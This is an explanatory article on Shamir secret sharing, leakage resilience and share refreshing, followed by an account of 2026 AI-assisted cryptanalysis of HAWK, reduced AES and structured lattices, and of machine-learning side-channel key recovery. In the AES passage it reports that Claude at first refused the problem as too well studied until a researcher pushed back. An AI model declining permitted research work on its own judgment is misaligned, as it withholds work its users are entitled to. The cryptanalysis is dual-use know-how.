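The prime modulus is also necessary. In whole numbers, holder 2's share would be 21. Subtracting twice any slope from 21 leaves an odd number, so holder 2 would know that the secret is odd. Working modulo 16 would leak the same fact. Modulo 17, every number has a half (half of 5 is 11, because twice 11 is 22, which leaves a remainder of 5), so the parity of the share gives no information about the secret.

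### The general proof

For a threshold of k the dealer uses a polynomial with k − 1 random coefficients,

f(x) = s + a<sub>1</sub>x + a<sub>2</sub>x<sup>2</sup> + … + a<sub>k−1</sub>x<sup>k−1</sup>

where s is the secret and the dealer draws each coefficient uniformly from 0 to p − 1. The prime p must be larger than both the secret and n. Holder i gets f(i).

Modulo a prime, exactly one polynomial of degree at most k − 1 passes through any k points with different x-values. If two different polynomials did, their difference would be zero at k x-values, but a nonzero polynomial of that degree has at most k − 1 zeros. So k holders can find the polynomial and compute f(0).

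If an adversary has k − 1 shares, any candidate secret adds a point at x = 0. That makes k points, and exactly one set of coefficients fits them. The dealer chose each of the p<sup>k−1</sup> possible sets with equal probability, so the adversary's shares had probability 1/p<sup>k−1</sup> of appearing, whatever the secret was. This meets the condition for perfect secrecy from the previous section. Shamir wrote that all values remain equally likely, which is true if they were equally likely to begin with.

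An adversary with k shares needs only school algebra to find the secret, so computing power makes no difference on either side of the threshold.

The proof covers only what the shares reveal, and a secret can be exposed in other ways. Shamir gave the example of a company that splits its key for digitally signing cheques so that any three executives can sign together. Anyone can check the signatures with a matching public key, and that key determines the private one, so an adversary with unlimited computing power could compute the signing key without seeing any shares. Splitting a 256-bit key for an ordinary cipher has the same weakness, because a long ciphertext determines its key. The whole system resists such an adversary only if the holders have shares of the data itself or of a one-time-pad key for it.

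Blakley's version is geometric. For a threshold of three, the secret is a point in space and each share is a plane through that point. Three planes normally meet in a single point and two meet in a line. Two holders therefore know that the point lies on their line, so to reveal nothing to them, the scheme must use a well-chosen function of the point, such as one coordinate, as the secret. Karnin and colleagues showed that both schemes fit one pattern. The dealer picks a random list of k numbers, and the secret and the shares are different weighted sums of the list. The scheme works if any k of these sums determine the list.

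### How large a share must be

Karnin and colleagues also proved that every share must have at least as much entropy as the secret:

H(V<sub>i</sub>) ≥ H(S)

where S is the secret and V<sub>i</sub> is any one share. Suppose that k − 1 holders have pooled their shares. Their uncertainty about the secret is still H(S). One more holder joins and the uncertainty drops to zero, so the newcomer's share supplied H(S) bits of information, and no value can supply more information than it has entropy. Any holder could have been the newcomer, so the bound applies to all of them.

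Shamir's scheme meets the bound, since each share is about as long as the secret. Splitting a one-gigabyte archive among five holders with a threshold of three takes five gigabytes of storage in total and two gigabytes of random coefficients. The storage and randomness required grow with the length of the secret, as the key does with the message under Shannon's bound, so the method suits short secrets better than bulk data.

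Using the coefficients to hold more messages saves space but can leak information. The magazine article *Sharing Secrets Among Friends* (1992) suggests doing this, but warns that the coefficients all have to be random, which real messages aren't. In the example modulo 17, the first message would be 11 and the second would be 5, so holder 1's share would be their sum, 16. If holder 1 can guess the second message, they can subtract it from the share to get the first. Karnin and colleagues analysed sharing of this kind and concluded that k − 1 holders may know nothing about any one secret and still know a good deal about two taken together.

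The bound is attainable because a threshold rule treats all holders alike. Some organisations want more complicated rules, such as letting the director and any auditor open the file together, but not two auditors. Shamir covered simple rankings by giving senior people several shares. For arbitrary rules, the known methods need much larger shares. *Resolving the Worst-Case Complexity of Linear Secret Sharing* (Nir, 2026) proves that, for any rule on n holders, a scheme built from weighted sums needs at most 2<sup>⌈n/2⌉−1</sup> + 1 numbers per share. For 20 holders that is 513 numbers each, where a threshold rule needs one.

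### Computing on shares

Shamir's cheque-signing device rebuilds the key every time it signs, so anyone who controls the device at that moment gets the key. In 1988 Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser and Avi Wigderson, and separately David Chaum, Claude Crépeau and Ivan Damgård, showed that holders can compute with shared secrets without reconstructing them.

The holders can add two shared secrets without sending any messages. Suppose they also have shares of the secret 3, from the line g(x) = 3 + 2x, which gives 5, 7 and 9. Each holder privately adds their two shares, and the sums are 4, 11 and 1 modulo 17. These are points on the line 14 + 7x, so they are shares of 14, which is 11 + 3.

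Multiplication takes more work. If each holder multiplies the two shares, the results are 12, 11 and 13. They lie on the product of the two lines, a curve of degree two whose value at x = 0 is 11 × 3 = 33, or 16 modulo 17. Three holders can still recover it, as 3 × 12 − 3 × 11 + 13 = 16, but the threshold has risen from two to three, and another multiplication would raise it again. To bring it back down, each holder splits its result into three pieces along a new random line, keeps one and sends the other two to the other holders. Each holder then combines its three pieces with the same weights, 3, −3 and 1, to get a share of 16 on a new line with a threshold of two. Any computation breaks down into additions and multiplications, so the holders can do all of it on shares and reveal only the final result.

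Multiplying shares from two polynomials of degree k − 1 gives points on a polynomial of degree 2k − 2, which takes 2k − 1 holders to recover. So n must be at least 2k − 1, and the k − 1 dishonest holders the scheme can tolerate are fewer than half. This limit applies to passive dishonesty, in which holders follow the protocol but pool what they see. Actively dishonest holders also send false values. Finding e false values among n takes n ≥ k + 2e, so if up to k − 1 holders may lie, n must be at least 3k − 2, and the liars are fewer than one third. *Local Leakage Resilience of Shamir Secret Sharing* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the same two fractions for the classical protocols. Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson proved that neither can be improved for computations in general.

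Both 1988 protocols assume that every pair of holders has a private channel. If the holders protect those channels with ordinary ciphers, the whole computation has only computational security. The opened result can also reveal the inputs. For example, two bidders who learn the sum of their bids can each subtract their own to find the other's.

### The adversary must have fewer than k shares

Every guarantee so far assumes that the adversary gets at most k − 1 shares, which the proof cannot ensure. The number of shares overstates the protection if one event can expose several of them. If five servers each hold a share but run the same software under one administrator's password, a single software flaw or stolen password may expose all five. The dealer's computer holds the secret and all the shares at once, so a programming fault there can break the scheme's secrecy before any shares are distributed.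 An adversary can also persuade or pay people to give up their shares.

The proof does not cover how the shares are delivered, which is a weak point. If the dealer sends all n shares over the internet under an ordinary cipher, an eavesdropper could record them and read every share once a later AI model broke the cipher. To keep the guarantee, the dealer has to deliver the shares by hand or encrypt each one with a one-time pad as long as the share.

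Holders can also lie about their shares. Suppose that holder 1 reports 15 when the true share is 16. The two holders compute 2 × 15 − 4 = 26, which leaves 9 modulo 17 instead of 11, so holder 2 gets the wrong secret. Holder 1 knows that the lie lowered the answer by 2 and can add it back to get the right one. Karnin and colleagues suggested checking shares with one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, but that check is only computationally secure. An authentication code, a short tag that the dealer computes from each share with a secret key, can catch most false shares without a hardness assumption.

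### One bit from every share

Shamir's proof covers an adversary who holds fewer whole shares than the threshold. It doesn't cover one who learns a little about every share, say by measuring how much power each holder's device uses. With XOR sharing, an adversary who reads the last bit of every share can XOR those bits to get the last bit of the secret. Sharing by addition modulo a prime leaks less, but according to *Security of Shamir's Secret-sharing against Physical Bit Leakage*, the same adversary can still tell certain pairs of secrets apart with an advantage of about 0.63<sup>n</sup> for n holders, or about 1% for ten.

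For Shamir's scheme, the answer depends heavily on the number system. Data centres use Reed–Solomon codes to spread a file over many servers as values of a polynomial, which have the same form as Shamir shares. *Repairing Reed-Solomon Codes* (Guruswami and Wootters, 2015) shows that a failed server's value can sometimes be recovered by downloading much less than k whole values from the others.

The field of 256 elements is a number system for bytes in which addition is XOR. With all 256 points in use and k = 128, the obvious repair downloads 1,024 bits, while their scheme downloads 255, one from each of the other servers. When the missing value is the secret, at x = 0, an adversary with 127 complete shares, or 1,016 bits, has no information about it, but an adversary with the right single bit from each of the 255 shares can compute it exactly.

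*Optimal Repair Schemes for Some Families of Full-Length Reed-Solomon Codes* (2017) describes the method, which uses the trace, a function that turns a byte into one bit so that the trace of a sum is the XOR of the traces. Eight suitable traces determine a byte. The values of a polynomial of low degree satisfy many linear equations, each of which gives the missing value in terms of the others. Guruswami and Wootters chose eight equations for which, after taking traces, each surviving value contributes the same single bit to all eight, multiplied by a known 0 or 1. XORing eight different selections of the 255 bits then gives the eight traces. For bytes, the number of points must exceed the threshold by at least 128, so the method doesn't threaten a byte-by-byte scheme with three or five holders.

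Numbers modulo an odd prime have no function like the trace. In 2018 Fabrice Benhamouda, Akshay Degwekar, Yuval Ishai and Tal Rabin asked what happens with such numbers if the adversary may pick any one-bit function for each share and see all n answers. They call a scheme resilient to local leakage if the answers have almost the same distribution whatever the secret is. They proved that Shamir sharing modulo a prime is resilient when k is at least 0.907n and n is large, and conjectured the same for k equal to any fixed fraction of n. Later proofs had lowered the bound to 0.668n by 2025, and that year the survey *List Recoverable Codes* still listed the case of k at or below n/2 as an open question.

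In October 2026 Nguyen proved resilience at a threshold slightly below half, (1/2 − 10<sup>−14</sup>)n. Sun and Wootters (2026), in *Improved Local Leakage Resilience of Shamir Secret Sharing*, independently proved it for some constant below half, and in November Zhang, Wang and Kong (2026), in *An Explicit Below Half Threshold Bound for the Local Leakage Resilience*, reached 0.489n. Proofs of this kind write the leak as a sum of terms, one for each linear equation that the shares satisfy. Many earlier ones added up the sizes of the terms and ignored their signs. For thresholds below half, that total can be large even when the actual leak is tiny, for example when every holder leaks whether the share is a perfect square modulo p. The proofs by Nguyen and by Sun and Wootters split the equations into two groups. New results on Reed–Solomon codes limit the contribution of equations that involve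 fewer shares, and the terms for equations that involve nearly all the shares mostly cancel.

AI contributed to this work on the defender's side. Sun and Wootters first proved the result for functions that output yes for about half of all possible shares, and OpenAI's ChatGPT 6-Astra extended the proof to arbitrary functions.

Boudgoust and Simkin (2026) showed in *Scale, Round, Break* that leaking about log<sub>2</sub> k bits from each share, plus a constant, is enough to break any scheme that recovers the secret as a weighted sum, over a field of any size. No proof can therefore show that such a scheme withstands that much leakage. The attack works because rough values of the parts of the sum add up to a rough value of the secret. In the example modulo 17, the secret is 2 × 16 − 4. Holder 1's part is 32, which leaves 15, and holder 2's part is −4, which is 13. Suppose each holder leaks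 only the part's position around a circle of 17 numbers, rounded to the nearest quarter-turn, which takes two bits. The adversary learns that the first part is 15, 16, 0, 1 or 2, and the second is 11, 12, 13 or 14. The secret must then lie between 9 and 16, which removes nine of the 17 candidates. More holders add more rounding errors, so each has to leak a slightly finer value. Making p bigger doesn't help, since only the position on the circle matters.

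| Scheme | Leak from each share | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Field of 256 elements, all points used, k = 128 | 1 chosen bit | Adversary recovers the secret |
| Any field, threshold k | About log<sub>2</sub> k bits plus a constant | Adversary can tell well-separated secrets apart |
| Modulo a prime, k at least 0.489n, n large | 1 bit, any function | Resilient |
| Modulo a prime, k a smaller fixed fraction of n | 1 bit, any function | Open |
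| Modulo a prime, k around n/log n | 1 bit | Attacks exist |
| Modulo a prime, k = 3, n large but at most √p | 3 bits | Adversary recovers the secret in some schemes |

The last row comes from *Repairing Reed-Solomon Codes over Prime Fields via Exponential Sums* (2024), and the one above it from work by Jesper Buus Nielsen and Mark Simkin. In the open range, results are stronger for most schemes than for the worst one. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 proof by Hwang and co-authors that, with restrictions on the size of the prime, almost all choices of the holders' x-values give resilience at every fixed fraction. The open range includes thresholds near n/3, which the protocols against active cheats use, and it is one place in this subject where better mathematics, from people or AI models, could still reveal an attack.

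The resilience theorems all concern large numbers of holders and give little information about a scheme with three or five. Nguyen also proved that when k is at least (1/2 + δ)n, the scheme survives a leak of (δ/24) log<sub>2</sub> n bits per share, rounded down. Since δ is below one half, this guarantee reaches one bit per share only with more than 2<sup>48</sup> holders, about 280 trillion. The theorem describes how the tolerable leak grows with n, but it gives no usable figure for a real system.

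Small schemes can be fragile, and Hwang, Maji and colleagues (2025) found in *Leakage-Resilience of Shamir's Secret Sharing* that careless choices of x-values let an adversary learn about the secret from single stored bits. Suppose p = 31, k = 2 and the x-values are 1 and 2. If the secret is 0, the second share is twice the first, and doubling modulo 31 rotates the five binary digits by one place, so 11 (01011) becomes 22 (10110). The last digit of the first share therefore always equals the second-to-last digit of the second. If the secret is 2, those digits differ in 30 cases out of 31, so reading these two stored bits is almost enough to tell the two secrets apart. Random x-values avoid most such coincidences. For fields like the 256-element one, Venkitesh (2026), in *Partial Derandomization for Leakage-Resilient Shamir's Secret Sharing over Composite Order Fields*, cites proofs that random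 x-values protect against an adversary who reads stored bits, and that schemes of this type are either secure against such reading or completely insecure.

### Replacing shares against slow theft

When a secret has to last for decades, an adversary might copy one share this year and another in three years, which would defeat a threshold of two. Shamir proposed replacing the shares without changing the secret, by drawing a new polynomial with the same value at x = 0. Stolen shares are then useful together only if they come from the same polynomial.

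The holders can do this without the dealer and without rebuilding the secret, by adding shares of zero. Suppose the refreshing line is 3x, with values 3, 6 and 9. The shares 16, 4 and 9 become 2, 10 and 1, which lie on 11 + 8x, so the secret is still 11. An adversary who stole the old share 16 and now steals the new share 10 would compute 2 × 16 − 10 = 22, which leaves 5 on division by 17. This wrong answer gives no clue to the secret, because for every possible secret exactly one old slope and one new slope fit the two stolen numbers. In practice each holder draws a random line through zero and sends the other holders their values on it, and everyone adds up what they receive. One honest holder's line is enough to make the refreshing line random. Cryptographers call this proactive secret sharing.

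With refreshing, the secret stays safe if an adversary gets fewer than k shares between one refresh and the next, rather than fewer than k ever. This works only if the holders destroy their old shares, including backups, because any k shares from the same edition still recover the secret. The refresh messages need the same protection as the shares. If an adversary has stolen holder 1's old share, 16, and reads the refresh value 3 sent to that holder, they can add the two to get the new share. A cheater can also corrupt a refresh by sending values that don't lie on a line through zero, so the holders need a way to check them.

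Regular refreshing also limits leaks of a few bits at a time. Each edition of the shares is random and independent of the last, so bits from different editions can't be combined to reveal more of any one share. Each edition can still leak a little about the secret, and these leaks add up. In a resilient scheme with many holders, the total stays negligible for a very long time. But in the example modulo 31, an adversary who reads the same two bits after every refresh soon becomes nearly certain whether the secret is 0 or 2.

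## What AI models have done to ciphers that rest on hard problems

One-time pads and secret shares need at least as much random material as the data they protect, which is too much for ordinary internet traffic. A browser and a website that have never communicated also start with no shared key. Public-key cryptography solves the second problem. Each party publishes one key and keeps a matching one private, and the two parties can then agree on a short secret key over an open line. The same idea makes digital signatures possible, which only the holder of the private key can produce and anyone with the public key can check.

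The security of these systems depends on how long it takes to work out a private key from a public one. Metz describes the two problems most of them rely on. RSA depends on the difficulty of finding two large prime numbers from their product, and the other family depends on a similar problem about elliptic curves. A large quantum computer could solve both quickly, so the US standards agency NIST has approved replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography. The main ones use lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. Once two parties share a short key, they often encrypt their messages with AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, which scrambles data in repeated rounds.

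In all these systems, an eavesdropper can normally see enough to determine the secret, so an adversary with unlimited computing power could compute it. The only obstacle is the length of the computation, and in 2026 AI models began to shorten it.

### The July attacks on HAWK and AES

In July the AI company Anthropic published two attacks found with its model Claude Mythos Preview. The model had earlier found programmers' mistakes in cryptographic software, but the new attacks exploit the mathematics of the algorithms (Anthropic, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026).

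The first target was HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review in a NIST competition. HAWK's security depends on the difficulty of working out how one lattice maps onto another. Earlier researchers had proved that an attacker could exploit a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the lattice, but they didn't know whether anyone could find one in HAWK's lattice until the model did.

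Several copies of the model worked together in a closed computing environment, with mathematical software and published papers. The person in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on project management. Two copies developed the main idea. The first rejected it too early as infeasible, the second found a way to exploit it, and after exchanging messages they agreed that it worked. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

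For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the expected cost of recovering a private key fell from 2<sup>64</sup> operations to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of 67 million. The processor in the earlier counting example would take about 3,000 years to count to 2<sup>64</sup> and less than half an hour to reach 2<sup>38</sup>. An attack step takes longer than a count, but the attack is practical at this size, and Anthropic released code that runs it. The larger versions remain out of reach, although Anthropic's estimates for them fell from 2<sup>150</sup> to 2<sup>108</sup> and from 2<sup>288</sup> to 2<sup>182</sup> (The Hacker News, 2026). Anthropic described the attack as halving HAWK's effective key size, but the exponents in these three estimates fell by between 28% and 41%.

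Doubling the keys would restore the security but remove much of HAWK's appeal. Nobody had deployed the scheme, and according to Coin Insider's *CIRG Launch Sparks AI Cryptography Speculation*, its designers withdrew it from the competition on 29 July.

The second target was AES-128, the version of AES with a 128-bit key, reduced from its full 10 rounds to seven. Cryptographers routinely attack shortened versions of a cipher to gauge its security margin. The best attacks on seven rounds calculate a large table of partial results in advance and then look for matches. At one stage the attacker had to try 256 values and look up each one. Claude devised a fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so a single lookup is enough. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but with further improvements the attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, depending on how one measures the running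 time.

The attack is still far from practical, even against the weakened cipher. The earlier work it builds on assumes that the attacker can get 2<sup>105</sup> messages of their choice encrypted under one key. At a billion messages a second, that would take more than a million billion years.

At first Claude would not work on the problem because it considered AES too well studied to yield anything new. A researcher replied that models tend to assume such problems are impossible and don't try, and Claude then rewrote its instructions to look for original ideas. It found the fingerprint over the next three days with only three more substantive prompts, all urging it to aim higher. Developing the attack took about a week and cost roughly $100,000, and two researchers took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

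Anthropic then tried other ciphers, with these preliminary results:

| Target | Best earlier attack | Attack found with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| LEA, 13 of 24 rounds | 2<sup>98</sup> pairs of messages, 2<sup>86</sup> steps | Fewer than 2<sup>30</sup> messages, under an hour on a desktop computer |
| Serpent-128, 6 of 32 rounds | More than 2<sup>70</sup> pairs of messages, 2<sup>90</sup> decryptions | Practical recovery of the key |
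| Salsa20, Poseidon and SHA-1 | Various | Less than 10 times faster |

The HAWK and LEA attacks are easier to trust than the AES one, because anyone can choose a random key and see whether the program recovers it.

### The November lattice papers

On 30 November Anthropic released four papers on lattices, written with unreleased Claude models. The most prominent one bears on ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the NIST standards for key agreement and signatures. Both use structured lattices, whose repeating pattern lets a small amount of data describe a large grid. The pattern allows shorter keys than unstructured lattices need, but it also gives attackers something to exploit.

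The paper gives a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, meaning that the exponent in its running time grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size. For large enough problems, such an algorithm is faster than any method whose exponent grows in proportion to the size, but for smaller ones it can be far slower. Suppose, using invented figures, that the old method needs 2<sup>n/10</sup> steps for a problem of size n, and the new one needs 2 to the power of (log<sub>2</sub> n)<sup>3</sup>. At n = 1,024 the old method takes about 2<sup>102</sup> steps and the new one 2<sup>1000</sup>. The new method is faster only when n is above roughly 35,000.

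Anthropic's algorithm has the same weakness at the sizes people use. Anthropic shared drafts with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a newly formed panel of 21 cryptographers who assess such discoveries. According to the government technology news site MeriTalk, the group found that at the standards' sizes the new method would need far more computing power than the best earlier attacks, which are themselves impractical. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports the group's estimate of the number of quantum operations needed, which has at least 302 digits. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) gives the requirement as 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum bits, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Since 2<sup>1000</sup> has 302 digits, the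 two figures probably come from the same estimate.

Anthropic found no better way for ordinary computers to attack any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on the unstructured ones. The other three papers strengthened the case for unstructured lattices. But Anthropic said that its long-term confidence in structured lattices had fallen, and CIRG thought it reasonable to expect improvements to the attack. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a CIRG member at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told NPR that the attack matters only in a world with quantum computers at least as large as the Earth. But the computer scientist Scott Aaronson worried that later advances might make the weakness exploitable, and described "a period of enormous volatility for cryptography".

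The paper also touches on an assumption in the design of ML-KEM, which grew out of a scheme called Kyber. ML-KEM's official security analysis treats the structured problem as unstructured because the best known attacks don't use the structure. That is still true at the sizes in use, but an algorithm now exists that uses the structure at larger sizes. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) had already pointed out in June that the theorem linking Kyber's security to the lattice problem is "non-tight", meaning that an attacker might break the scheme with noticeably less work than it takes to solve the problem.

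A bigger claim about lattices had failed two years earlier. In April 2024 Yilei Chen, a researcher in Shanghai, announced a much faster quantum algorithm for lattice problems, and other experts found an error in it within eight days. TechTarget's *RSAC panel debates confidence in post-quantum cryptography* (2024) reports that Tal Rabin, one of the four cryptographers who first asked how Shamir shares withstand leaks, responded by calling hardness assumptions a kind of social belief system, in which trust grows the longer an algorithm survives.

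### The findings that the companies have not published

Two days after the lattice papers, the US National Security Agency (NSA) said that leading AI companies had reported "recent discoveries that impact the security" of some cryptography in use (Arab News, *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*). The same day, the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the cybersecurity agency CISA said in a joint statement that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (CBS News, *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*). The agencies did not name any affected system.

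On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic said that the warning was unrelated to the lattice papers, which many people had connected with it because of the timing. Researchers at each company, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies reported them to the government and are withholding the methods. Both plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

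Outsiders looking for clues to the weaknesses most often suspect P-256, an elliptic curve used in the certificates that prove a website is genuine. Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting certificates that depend on an issuing authority's P-256 key. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, is also moving away from the curve. Of 629 million certificates issued in November, 27.5% came from authorities that sign with P-256 keys, according to Infobae's *Chrome mostrará advertencia en páginas web con ciertos certificados de seguridad* (2026). Someone who computed one of those keys could issue false certificates and impersonate other websites.

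The evidence that P-256 is the weak system remains circumstantial. Mozilla said it had no inside information, but it understood that non-quantum attacks on at least one system had advanced substantially. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptography consultant quoted in CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning*, saw no sign that the browser makers believe a practical break exists.

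In late November there was a rumour that an AI company had broken the common 2048-bit version of RSA. Metz reported that nobody had, but OpenAI and Anthropic have not said which systems their findings affect, so RSA could be among them. A paper of 23 November used AI to make a future quantum attack on 2048-bit RSA more efficient, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors*.

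The NSA warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. This makes breaking a key-agreement method worse than breaking a signature scheme. Replacing a broken signature scheme stops new forgeries, but an adversary who recorded conversations under a broken key-agreement method can still read them after the method is replaced.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and P versus NP

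AI has also refuted a hardness assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n yes-or-no variables can be set to meet a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. Trying every combination takes up to 2<sup>n</sup> attempts. Faster methods existed, but their exponents still grew in proportion to n, and the hypothesis was that every method's exponent must. In October 2026 an OpenAI model found a method whose exponent grows more slowly, as the New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). A computer checked the proof, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow noted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published its own method the same month in *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

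Many theorists had proved that particular other problems have no fast solution if the hypothesis is true. Those theorems are still valid, but they no longer give any reason to think the other problems are hard.

The refutation does not by itself break any cipher, because an exponent can grow more slowly than n and still be very large. An attacker could write the search for an AES-128 key as a 3-SAT puzzle, but describing all the steps of the scrambling would take tens of thousands of variables. If the exponent were, for illustration, the square root of n, a puzzle with 30,000 variables would have an exponent of about 173, and the attack would be slower than trying all 2<sup>128</sup> keys. RSA never relied on the hypothesis. Mathematicians have known for decades how to factor numbers with an exponent that grows more slowly than the number's length, which is why RSA keys are so much longer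 than AES keys.

The larger question, P versus NP, is still open. It asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Breaking a short-key cipher is such a problem, since an attacker can quickly test a candidate key on a known message. If P equals NP, there is a method that finds these keys in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the key length. Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that the practical effect would still depend on how efficient the method was. A method that takes n<sup>100</sup> steps for a key of length n counts as fast in complexity theory but would be useless in practice.

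A proof that P and NP differ would not make today's ciphers provably secure. It would show that some problems have hard cases, whereas a cipher needs almost every key to be hard to find. Factoring could also be easy even if P and NP differ.

### Trying every key

AES-256 has 2<sup>256</sup> possible keys. A billion computers, each testing a billion billion keys a second, would need around 4 × 10<sup>42</sup> years to try them all. A quantum computer running Grover's algorithm, a search method, could reduce the work to about 2<sup>128</sup> steps, which MTSI's *The Current State of Encryption Capabilities 2026* (2026) still describes as infeasible. A more capable AI model would not test the keys any faster than a simple program on the same hardware.

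This argument limits only attackers who have no better method than trying keys. The simple substitution cipher has far too many keys to try by hand, yet newspaper readers solve such puzzles with a pencil by counting common letters. SIKE, another candidate in NIST's post-quantum process, was broken by an attack that took an hour on a laptop. Nobody has proved that AES-256 has no shortcut, so its number of keys is not a proven limit. For a family of ciphers with ever longer keys, a proof that no fast attack exists would also prove that P and NP differ, which is still an open problem.

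A successful attack proves that a cipher is weaker than people thought, but failed attacks prove only that those attempts didn't work. HAWK passed two years of review before the model weakened it in 60 hours. One of the two Claude copies that developed the attack had first rejected the idea behind it, and the AES result came only after a researcher refused to accept that there was nothing to find.

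Failed attacks still help people choose between systems. CIRG described Anthropic's failure to find better attacks on unstructured lattices as "meaningful evidence" of their security. Chris Peikert, a member of the group, wants AI companies to publish their unsuccessful attempts as well as their successes. But such a record is weak evidence of what a stronger model would find next year. By Anthropic's account, language models went in one year from failing against the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed.

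None of the 2026 results applies to a correctly used one-time pad. The attack on HAWK starts from a public key, which determines the private key, and the attack on AES starts from a vast number of messages encrypted under one key, which determine that key. As the counting proof showed, a pad's ciphertext fits every message of the same length equally well, so even a faster method can't use it to work out which one was sent. The proof also doesn't assume that any problem is hard, so it would still hold if a problem thought to be hard turned out to be easy.

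AES is often used in a way that resembles a one-time pad. It stretches a short key into a far longer stream of bits, as Morehouse's tape loops did, and the sender XORs that stream with the message. The secrecy lasts only as long as nobody finds an efficient way to exploit the difference in length.

### Replacing one assumption with others

Officials and cryptographers advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography, and to move faster. CIRG's reasoning, reproduced in the newsletter thezvi, was that delay would prolong the use of older systems, which a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources than the new lattice attack needs. The group recommended using the highest security level each application can support and designing systems so that their owners can quickly replace one algorithm with another. It also urged NIST to standardise more schemes with different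 foundations, even if they are somewhat less efficient.

According to MeriTalk, the NSA asked operators of national security systems to list where they use vulnerable cryptography, buy equipment with enough memory and processing power for future algorithms, and plan to replace hardware they can't update. A separate June memorandum from the White House budget office (OMB), *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), covers most civilian federal agencies. It requires their most important systems to have post-quantum key agreement by the end of 2030 and post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031.

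Migration protects against known quantum attacks and, if the companies' account is right, against the undisclosed weaknesses, but it still depends on unproved assumptions. The NSA's approved list (Stern, 2026) relies on ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for general signatures. Both use structured lattices, so one discovery about lattices could damage both. For signing software updates, the list also includes schemes built on hash functions, which reduce a file to a short fingerprint. These schemes assume instead that nobody can find a file to match a given fingerprint. Infobae reports that Google's certificate service has made RSA chains its default in place of some that it now discourages, which replaces one old assumption with another.

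Hybrids guard against the failure of a single assumption. The one Google recommends for websites combines X25519, an elliptic-curve method, with ML-KEM. The browser and the website agree on one secret by each method and derive the session key from both. In its simplest form this works like the two-holder XOR scheme, so an attacker who breaks only one method still can't find the session key. An attacker who recorded the exchange and can break both methods gets the key. An unbounded adversary can always break both, because each method's public messages determine its secret. Two parties who want a shared key without relying on any hardness assumption have to deliver it physically or generate it by quantum key distribution.

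## Experiments that reach a secret without breaking the cipher

Even a key delivered by hand has to go into a machine, and the machine's power use, timing and message lengths can reveal information. The secrecy proofs assume an adversary who sees only the ciphertext. In laboratory tests, researchers have also given the adversary information of this kind, and machine learning has been good at using it.

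### Reading a key from a chip's power use

The power a chip draws varies slightly with the values it is handling. An attacker can buy chips of the same type as the target, run them with known keys, and train a neural network to predict those values from recordings of the chips' power draw. The attacker then applies the network to a recording from the target.

Dubrova, in *Solving AES-SAT Using Side-Channel Hints*, used this method to recover complete AES-128 keys, each from a single power measurement. Dubrova recorded 10,000 encryptions on each of two small microcontrollers, trained ten networks in about 30 hours on an ordinary PC, and attacked three other chips of the same model. AES starts by scrambling sixteen bytes, each of which depends on one byte of the key. The networks predicted each byte correctly about 85% of the time, but got all sixteen right in only 14% of the recordings. An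 attacker can raise the success rate by searching for the mistakes. Allowing for two wrong bytes raises it to about 63% and takes just over a minute, and allowing for three raises it to 79% and takes 26 hours.

The rest of the recording removes most of this difficulty. The later rounds of AES depend on the same key, so the networks can predict 144 bytes across nine rounds. Dubrova gave the networks' highest-confidence predictions and a description of AES as 188,664 conditions to a SAT solver, a program for problems like 3-SAT. If 60 of the 144 bytes are known, the solver typically finds the key in under a second. With the solver, the attack consistently recovered the full key within an hour.

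The attacker in this test had physical access to the target and full control of similar chips. Dubrova warns that many published tests are easier than real attacks. Some use simulated measurements, which leave out temperature changes and unstable power supplies. Others use the same chip for training and attack, although chips of the same model differ. In Dubrova's test, the networks' success on the first round's bytes ranged from 78% to 91% across the three targets. In other published tests, researchers recover one byte and assume that the rest would be as easy, but an 85% chance for one byte became a 14% chance for sixteen.

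Some chips use masking as a defense, splitting each sensitive value into two XOR shares, but one recording can pick up leaks from both. In *Exploring Feature Selection Scenarios for Deep Learning-based Side-channel Analysis*, Perin, Wu and Picek attacked masked AES with networks of at most eight hidden layers, which were given no information about where the shares appeared in the recording. On a public set of electromagnetic recordings, the best networks found one byte of the key, though not the whole key, from a single recording. The 50,000 training recordings and the recordings under attack came from the same chip using the same key.

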